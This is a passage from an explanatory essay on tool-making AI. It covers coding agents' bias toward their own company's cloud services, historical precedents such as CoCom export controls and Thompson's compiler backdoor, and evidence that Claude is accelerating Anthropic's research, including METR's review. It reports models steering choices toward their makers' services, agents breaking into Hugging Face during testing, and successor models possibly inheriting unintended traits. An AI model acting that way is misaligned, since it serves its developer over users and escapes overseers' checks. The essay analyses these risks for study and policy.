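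In another test, the researchers supplied the first file themselves to three of the models. Later files used the same provider as the first file 78.2% of the time when that provider was the model's own company, and 50.3% of the time when it was a competitor. An early choice therefore influences later ones even when the model didn't make it, and the influence is stronger when the choice matches the model's existing preference. This fairly directly supports the view that early defaults matter, at least within a single project.

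Working step by step seems to strengthen the preference in some models, which suggests that the agents' larger bias didn't come only from seeing all ten tasks at once. Amazon's share of the four main files was 70.0% when Nova Pro worked as an agent, but 23.3% when it wrote the whole project in a single reply without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed a large difference, but GPT-5.4 Mini changed little.

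None of these tests reveals the cause. Google's models may have learned from more of Google's documentation without anyone wanting to promote its cloud business, and Catal and colleagues make no claim about intent. As with Moses's bridges, the effect is poor evidence of a motive. It can also be debatable which services count as those of a model's own company. GPT-5.4's agent bias falls from 6.9 points to 2.3, which is not clearly different from zero, if Microsoft's services are not counted as OpenAI's own.

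Catal and colleagues measured choices in code but did not follow real projects to see whether anyone later found it expensive to leave. In Arthur's model, a tilt much smaller than 39 points would almost always decide the winner. But companies that buy cloud services can compare prices and plan ahead, unlike the users in Arthur's model. Newer AI models may also behave differently from those in the benchmark.

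### Libraries and languages in older models

Models strongly favored certain libraries, or packages of ready-made code, before agents were common. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 525 Python tasks and recorded which libraries each model used. All eight relied heavily on the same three, including NumPy, which handles calculations on large arrays of numbers. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, the reference solution did not. The prompt told the models to use an outside library, which could have encouraged unnecessary ones, but other wordings gave similar results.

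Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. The models used pandas, a library for tables of data, in 58% of tasks, and never used Polars, a newer alternative whose following on GitHub was growing twice as fast. This suggests that a new library may have trouble gaining users through AI-written code even if programmers like it.

The models also preferred Python when the project suited another language. Twist and colleagues described five projects in which speed was especially important, such as a trading platform that has to react almost instantly. Across eight models and five projects, Python was the most common choice in 23 of 40 cases (58%), and no model ever used Rust, a fast language that prevents many memory errors. The models' recommendations were a poor guide to what they would do. When the researchers asked for a ranking of the best languages instead of code, the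 top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

Variety was also associated with another default, the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The closed models had a default temperature of 1.0 and used a wider range of libraries in new projects than the open-weight models, whose defaults were 0.6 to 0.7. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't establish whether the higher temperature caused the variety. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that newer coding agents use more varied libraries when they work on existing projects.

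Findings like these are more useful for predicting how people's tools will work than what people will do with them. If an agent usually chooses Google's services, one can guess where a new application will keep its data, but not whether it will book medical appointments or collect stolen passwords. Defaults therefore address only part of the worry about unforeseen uses, and help most with faults and dependencies that many otherwise different tools share.

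### What shared defaults are good for

A common default can be useful even if nobody chose it carefully. Twist and colleagues point out that Python is easy to read and that code built on established libraries tends to work. Programs that use the same components are also easier to combine. A beginner who asks for a small website may be much better off with a sensible default than with a list of twenty options.

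Shared components make checking easier too. A reviewer who knows NumPy can more quickly read a program that uses it than one built on an obscure alternative. Repairs also spread more easily through a shared library than through programs that a model wrote separately, but the library's faults spread more easily too.

A default that leads most programs to the same open-source library is much less worrying than one that leads them to a service controlled by one company. If NumPy's maintainers took it in a direction that users disliked, others could copy the code and develop it themselves. Customers who depend on one company's cloud service cannot do this, and the company can raise its prices or withdraw the service.

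### Keeping other choices open

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what the alternatives are. In Catal and colleagues' direct test, a list of suitable services changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias from 30.9 points to −3.5 but raised Nova Pro's from 4.9 to 16.8. For agents, the list reduced Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 points to 10.6 but left Gemini 2.5 Flash's at about 39.

Whoever writes the list also influences which service agents choose. Agents chose their own company's service 67.3% of the time when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last. When the list left it out, they chose it only 0.7% of the time, although the prompt allowed unlisted services. A customer with a strong reason to prefer one service should therefore name it in the request instead of relying on a neutral list.

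Portability means designing a program so that its owner can move it to another supplier. A programmer can put all the code that deals with one company's storage service into a single file, which the rest of the program uses through general commands such as "save" and "load". Changing supplier then means rewriting only that file. This design takes extra work at the start and may rule out features that only one supplier offers. It is probably worth the effort for a hospital's records but not for a weekend project.

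Open standards go further, because several suppliers agree to work in the same way. Two of the messaging services in VIBench, from IBM and Confluent, work with the same programming library because both support Kafka, an open-source messaging system. A customer can move between them largely by changing the server address and login details. In Arthur's model, full compatibility would let users of A and B both gain from the total number of adopters. That gain would be the same for either choice, so people would choose the technology they preferred, however large the other's lead.

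Without a common standard, early action is much cheaper. In the example with a preference of 10 and a gain of 0.5, when A's lead reaches 21, A is worth only 0.5 more than B to people who naturally prefer B, so a slightly larger subsidy for B would win them back. At a lead of 100, A is worth 40 more to them, and a subsidy of 5 would have no effect. A subsidy above 60 would attract even the people who naturally prefer A, and could drive A out of the market. Arthur warned that governments trying to keep two such technologies in balance face this difficulty.

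AI may also make it cheaper to switch suppliers. In the experiment that de Moura describes, Claude rewrote an entire compression library in another language, and an agent could move a program from one cloud service to another. This is a serious objection to the claim that early defaults will last, because rewriting code has been much of the cost of leaving a supplier. But customers would still bear the costs of moving large amounts of data, ending contracts and retraining staff. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, but a typist who used it still had to learn the new layout.

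## Earlier technologies that make tools

Remington, which finished the QWERTY layout, was a gun maker. According to the economist Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the typewriter's problems remained unsolved until Remington's machinists took them on. Skills and machines moved between industries in this way throughout the nineteenth century, mostly without anyone planning it. The later uses of earlier tool-making technologies were therefore often hard to foresee and control too, which matters when judging claims that tool-making AI is unusual in this respect.

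### Machine tools and their customers

Machine tools are powered machines that cut or shape metal, such as lathes, drills and milling machines. Rifles and bicycles have very different uses, but factories made both by turning, drilling, milling and grinding metal parts to exact sizes. Rosenberg called this sharing of processes across industries "technological convergence". Because of it, a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could often sell the solution to another.

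Nobody who designed a machine for musket parts in the 1820s could have planned for cars. Workers at the federal armoury in Harpers Ferry were forging gun parts with shaped metal blocks, called dies, by 1827, and sewing-machine makers were using this method by 1856. In 1878 Albert Pope built his first bicycle in a sewing-machine factory in Connecticut. Toolmakers later developed new lathes for bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders used these to make crankpins. After 1900, carmakers became the toolmakers' largest customers and bought 25–30% of their output.

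Machine tools spread slowly, however. In *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, Ross Thomson (2010) estimates that American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820 and about 1,050,000 in 1930. Inventors patented less than one metalworking lathe a year around 1840 and more than 90 around 1920. Coding agents have a similar range of customers, since a bank and a games studio both need someone to write and test code. In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, Timothy Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's idea of convergence to information technology more generally.

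Experts were also bad at foreseeing the uses of other inventions. Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* collects several examples. Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies and navies to use radio for private messages, and did not think of broadcasting. The New York Times reported the transistor deep inside the paper and suggested that it might improve hearing aids. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications.

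The lawyers' mistake is understandable, because a laser was of no use to a telephone company until engineers could combine it with optical fibre. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000. Rosenberg argues that new technologies usually start out primitive, so forecasters have to guess how they will improve and what else people will invent to go with them. He calls his evidence anecdotal, and he chose famous inventions, so it can't establish how often forecasts fail. But it does show that surprising later uses are not unique to AI.

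### Selling the machines that make submarines

Governments have tried before to control tools because of what people could make with them. In January 1950 the United States and its allies began to coordinate their exports to communist countries through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement". All members had to agree on what to restrict, but no treaty bound them. The committee had a staff of about a dozen and could not punish anyone who broke the rules.

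An American defence task force advised officials to focus export controls on manufacturing know-how and "keystone" production equipment, because these would help the Soviet Union more than finished products would. Controls on AI chips rest on much the same reasoning.

Officials could often recognise a dangerous export. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed eight sales to the Soviet bloc and found that officials had recognised and discussed the military risk in seven. In the eighth, they missed the risk and licensed a product containing technology critical to anti-submarine warfare.

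CoCom's most famous failure involved a risk that it had recognised. In 1979 a Soviet trade agency sought machines that could mill large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell four for about $17 million, and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg agreed to supply the computers that guided them. The machines could control nine axes of movement at once, so they could cut complex curved surfaces accurately. Exporters needed special permission to sell the Soviet Union machines that controlled more than two axes at once.

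Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg falsely declared the machines as two-axis models for an electricity project in Leningrad. Wicken (1988) explains in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* ("Quiet propeller in a political storm") that customs officers could not inspect the goods and relied on the exporters' paperwork. Staff from both companies then travelled to a Leningrad shipyard to install the machines. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, these with five axes, disguised as drilling machines.

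CoCom learned of the sale in December 1985, more than four and a half years after Kongsberg signed its contract. A man who had lost his job at the trading firm that arranged the deal wrote to the committee, apparently after failing to get money for his silence. In another account, American officials first became suspicious because Soviet submarines were getting quieter. Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems since 1974. Wicken says this was partly because the division that made them was close to bankruptcy. Many European engineers also saw the export rules as a way to protect American industry, and felt little obligation to obey them.

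American politicians were furious, and some claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth and that new detection equipment would cost $30 billion. Wicken gives good reasons to doubt that the machines had such a large effect. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements, which began in the late 1960s, had been halving the noise every three years. At that rate, it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years without any imported machines. Much of the noise came from the engines, and American shipyards still made propellers largely by hand. The machines probably helped most by letting the Soviet navy replace its propellers faster.

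Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, two of the parent company's top executives resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. These penalties could not undo the sale. But the deal involved brokers, two manufacturers and teams of visiting engineers, so there were many people who could report it. Someone who copies an AI model may need no help, and there may be no witnesses to report the copying.

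### Compilers and inherited faults

A compiler, which turns programmers' source code into machine code, is itself a program, so programmers normally use an existing compiler to translate a new one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained that a compiler could contain a hidden fault that it added to other programs, including later compilers that it translated. Reviewers could read every line of a new compiler's source code and find nothing wrong, because the fault would enter during translation.

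Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, had taken the idea from an Air Force study of an older system, Multics. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow this rule, since even a programmer who wrote all their own software would run it on someone else's chips. In practice, people trust a compiler because they trust its makers and because many others have used it without trouble.

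The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later showed that people can also check a suspect compiler for this kind of fault by rebuilding it with the help of an unrelated compiler and comparing the results. The comparison works because compilers follow fixed rules, so a clean compiler should come out exactly the same either way.

Thompson's compiler, which could pass a hidden fault to new compilers built with it, is the closest precedent for one AI model helping to build another. In both cases, reading the instructions for the new product would not reveal what it had inherited. But somebody had to plant the fault in the compiler, whereas a model might pass on a trait that nobody intended. Wheeler's check, which compares two builds of the same compiler, is also hard to adapt to AI models, because two sound training runs can produce different weights and a mismatch would not prove that anything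 was wrong.

### Export rules for software

Governments have also tried to control software exports. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Supporters of a free encryption program called PGP got around this by printing its source code in a book, which they could legally send abroad. People in other countries scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

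To comply with the restrictions, American companies had made weaker versions of their products for foreign customers, and many websites continued to support the weak encryption. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had largely abandoned the restrictions, researchers discovered that attackers could force some secure connections to use it. This left Americans exposed as well as the foreigners whose security the restrictions were meant to weaken.

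By then a similar dispute had begun over software for breaking into computers. During the Arab Spring of 2011, it emerged that repressive governments had been using Western products to spy on dissidents (Lawfare, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed to control exports of such products. The arrangement has more than 40 members, and Russia was one of them at the time of the agreement. It targets no particular country, and the Carnegie Endowment (2016) points out that members cannot veto one another's exports.

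The new rules covered systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software", but not the software itself. The drafters apparently hoped this exclusion would let security researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious code, which they need to build defences.

Many researchers thought the distinction would fail. A bank may hire an auditor to break into its network to find weak points, and the auditor needs much the same tools as a criminal. Just Security, a site on security law and policy, questioned whether an auditor's intrusion software really differed from the program that installs it. An opinion article in The Hill warned that almost anyone who shared certain defensive software across a border would have needed a licence.

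When the American government proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, it received a "deluge of public comments", according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). It put the proposal on hold and asked the other members to change the wording. In December 2016, the members agreed only to minor changes, SecurityWeek reported. A year later, they exempted work on disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks. The United States adopted its own rules in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

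The wording would also fit tool-making AI badly, because it applies to software "specially designed or modified" for the restricted purpose. A small program made for security auditors could easily meet that description, but a general coding agent probably would not, even if it could write better intrusion software, because its developer designed it to write all kinds of programs.

### Genetic engineering and Asilomar

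In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied it whenever they divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues raised concerns. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter promising to hold off on certain risky experiments and asking researchers around the world to do the same.

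Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and others were biological, such as using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. The participants wanted to postpone a few experiments altogether, including some with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

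The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American research in biology, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke them risked losing their grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but mostly did. The NIH began to relax its requirements within three years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared. Bacteria were producing human insulin for patients by 1982.

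Asilomar, often cited as a model for AI, had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same funder. The pause was also short, lasting about seven months before the meeting. Berg and his colleagues had already stopped the experiments that worried them, whereas *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, asked for the means to slow down later.

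The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but voluntary restraint among scientists could not stop their government's secret weapons programme, which was expanding at the time and would use genetic engineering to make microbes more dangerous.

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus far deadlier by adding a gene to it. The modified virus killed even some vaccinated mice. The researchers had followed the safety rules, but those rules helped more with keeping organisms inside a laboratory than with predicting what a new combination of genes would do.

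### What is new about tool-making AI

The times in this comparison are only rough, because they depend on when one starts counting and which uses one considers new.

| Technology | Who designs the product | Cost of copying the product | Time until an unforeseen use | Available control point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Engineers | High, since each copy needs materials and machine time | About 29 years from forging gun parts to forging sewing-machine parts | Makers of advanced machines | CoCom took over four years to learn of the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale |
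| Compilers | Programmers; the compiler translates by fixed rules | Almost nothing | No clear date; Thompson's concern was a hidden fault | Suppliers of compilers | An unrelated compiler can help expose the fault |
| Encryption and intrusion software | Programmers | Almost nothing | No clear date; defenders and attackers use similar tools | Exporters | Governments dropped most encryption limits and narrowed the intrusion rules |
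| Genetic engineering | Scientists choose the DNA | Low in a laboratory, since organisms copy themselves | 26 years from Asilomar to the mousepox result | Laboratories and research funders | The pause held, and the NIH later relaxed its rules |
| Tool-making AI | People set the goal, and the model often decides the details | Almost nothing for software, but high for most physical products | Sometimes before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing | Chips, data centres, developers and unreleased weights | Undecided |

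Most features of tool-making AI that worry people have precedents in earlier technologies. Machine tools spread to industries that their inventors never considered, and a compiler can pass on a fault its users cannot see. People could copy encryption software faster than governments could restrict it. Bacteria reproduce without help from the scientist who altered them.

A coding agent combines three properties that no earlier technology had together. It can make design decisions that no person has considered, its product costs almost nothing to copy, and that product may itself be able to design further tools. A lathe can cut parts for a better lathe, but an engineer has to design them. A compiler can translate a better compiler but cannot invent one. Bacteria copy themselves and mutate, but they do not work towards a goal that a person has given them.

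The history of earlier technologies gives more support to the claim that AI is harder to control than to the claim that its uses are harder to foresee. Experts failed to predict broadcasting and fibre-optic telephone calls, so AI's uses would have to be very surprising to be harder to foresee than those of earlier technologies. Control over earlier technologies usually depended on something slow, scarce or visible, such as a two-storey milling machine or a specialised laboratory, but software that an AI system writes can spread without any of these.

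Many AI-designed products will still depend on earlier tool-making technologies. A factory has to make the car transmission that GPT-6 Astra designs, and someone who wants to build a virus from an AI-generated sequence may have to order DNA from a company that screens its customers. Older controls remain useful for these products, although the Toshiba case shows that relying on paperwork is risky.

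Training a frontier successor model takes a large data centre, which is at least as conspicuous as a milling machine, but copying the finished weights takes only storage and a network connection. Regulators therefore have a much better chance of controlling a successor before its developer releases it than afterwards. They may also have less time to learn than they had with machine tools. Those took a century to spread through American industry, while Claude's part in Anthropic's research has grown within months.

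## How far AI-built AI can be forecast and checked

Claude led none of Anthropic's model research in February 2026 and 26% of it in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches half in early 2027 and all of it in early 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a curve that levels off at 40% would fit the two figures equally well. Choosing between such curves requires knowing what people can forecast about AI and having some way to check the company's numbers.

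### Average performance, particular abilities and uses

To forecast a large model's average performance, developers train several small models, measure how the error falls as they add data and computation, and extend the curve. If each doubling of computation removes 10% of the reducible error (the error that training can still remove), about 35% of it (0.9^10) remains after ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as much computation. Real curves are smooth enough that developers use them to plan expensive training runs.

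Particular abilities are harder to forecast, because a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long task. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.9^20 of its attempts, or about 12%. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. A developer who knew only that accuracy per step would rise by nine points could easily fail to expect such a large increase in completed tasks.

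Something similar may explain a result that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The test conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is still a good example of a surprise, because a record of only failures gives forecasters little to extrapolate from.

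Combining many tests into one score smooths out such jumps. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September. At the old rate, that gain would have taken just over four months. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that the new score was above the earlier trend. A forecast based on that trend would have correctly predicted a higher score but expected it later.

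The evaluation group METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, instead of every seven as before. Another year of growth would turn 12 hours into 96 at the faster rate and about 39 at the slower one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

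Such forecasts are getting harder to verify. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours by converting its gain on the Epoch index over Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, into 2.86 doublings of the horizon. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks could not measure much beyond that.

In June METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, answers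 to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Uses are even harder to forecast, because they depend on people as well as on the model. A model's use can have side effects even when the developer chooses the users. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of a restricted programme for improving security, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, faster than people could repair them.

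### What Anthropic reports about itself

Public benchmarks are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up AI development, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This may understate Claude's share, because the records have gaps and ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. However, these figures don't measure Claude's share of the total work, since someone still has to decide what the code is for.

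Code output per engineer at Anthropic was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that this overstates the gain in productivity. Output had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

Staff estimates are no easier to interpret. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the fourfold gain were real, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI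 and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all started from the same code. But the task suits AI unusually well, since people have fixed the goal in advance and a computer can score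 every attempt.

An experiment from April 2026 came closer to real research. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model that did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one that did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

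Choosing what to do next is a large part of research. Anthropic tested how well Claude models do this, using 129 decisions from real work sessions in which the researcher's chosen direction turned out to be a detour. Each model was given the session up to that decision and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

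These percentages cannot show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' ideas won only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a project does not know which kind of moment it is. The results are better evidence that the models are improving, since the later model did better on the same decisions. But Claude judged the results, so the risk of shared blind spots in code review applies here too. Claude was also the judge when Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks had risen by 50 points in six months, to 76%.

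Human review of code is not the only new bottleneck. Staff also have more ideas, tools and simulations than they have time to pursue.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check on such figures so far. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

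Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer program or a language model can mark. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

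The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on assumptions about how much harder the hardest tasks are than the rest. With other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change in pace, to 2.9.

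When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same pace as before. The unreleased models fit that account poorly.

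METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. If the pace had doubled and the causes added together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher thought the biggest factor was probably hiring.

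The result surprised close observers. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says that METR also found no bottleneck holding progress back. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

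Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly training methods are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Halfway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions affected them, which makes its report considerably more credible than a company's own announcement. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the main finding significant despite these limits. That seems fair for the direction of the change, but the published evidence is too thin to support a precise estimate of its size.

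### Amdahl's law and three rival models

If engineers produce eight times as much code, why has progress only doubled? One answer is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that applies to any process with several parts:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could be at most five times faster.

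Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent writing code, and writing code becomes eight times faster. The project then takes 50 + 6.25 = 56.25 hours, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. The one-half share is invented, but the example shows that code output can rise eightfold while the project's overall pace roughly doubles.

*When AI Builds AI*, the CSET workshop report, describes four models of automated research: Amdahl's law, the explosion, the fizzle and the expanding pie.

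The table gives invented figures for the pace of progress under each model, where 1 is the pace before AI helped much.

| Model | First year | Second year | Third year | Assumption behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 2 | 4 | 8 | Better AI keeps doubling the pace |
| Fizzle | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | AI's abilities approach a limit |
| Amdahl's law | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | AI does 60% of the work 6, then 12, then 24 times faster |
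| Expanding pie | 2 | 3 | 4 | AI and new kinds of human work both add to progress |

All four models give matching results in the first year, roughly the period METR studied, but differ enormously by the third. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is also too wide to distinguish most of their results in the second year.

Other evidence also fits more than one model. The queue for code review seems to fit Amdahl's law, but it could disappear if AI became good enough to do the reviewing. In the example of the 100-hour project, raising AI's share from 80% to 95% would cut the time from 28 hours to 14.5. The account of the researcher who credited hiring partly supports the expanding pie. A fizzle could be hard to recognise, because scores also level off when an AI model has solved nearly everything in the test. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point.

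Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's finding to argue that an explosion is a serious possibility. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She attributes progress mainly to better training methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, their pace has to more than double for the overall pace to double. If each source used to supply half of the progress, methods would now have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for methods improving between two and three times as fast.

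Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so that methods improve only by the square root of a gain in labour. A two- to threefold improvement in methods would then require researchers to be four to nine times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 in informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

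The estimate that researchers must become ten times as productive to double the pace of progress is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, they would need to be only about three to five times as productive, before allowing for the harder discoveries. The estimate can also be used to support opposite forecasts. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Someone who believes in Amdahl's law could reply that a tenfold gain in productivity has only doubled the pace, so a further tenfold gain might achieve even less.

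Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does much of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. It has seen no sign that improvement is slowing, but admits that apparently exponential growth may be the early part of a curve that flattens.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its capabilities advance, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI's part in the research plausibly caused the speedup, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

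Before the threshold took its current form, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared later. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and coarse answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

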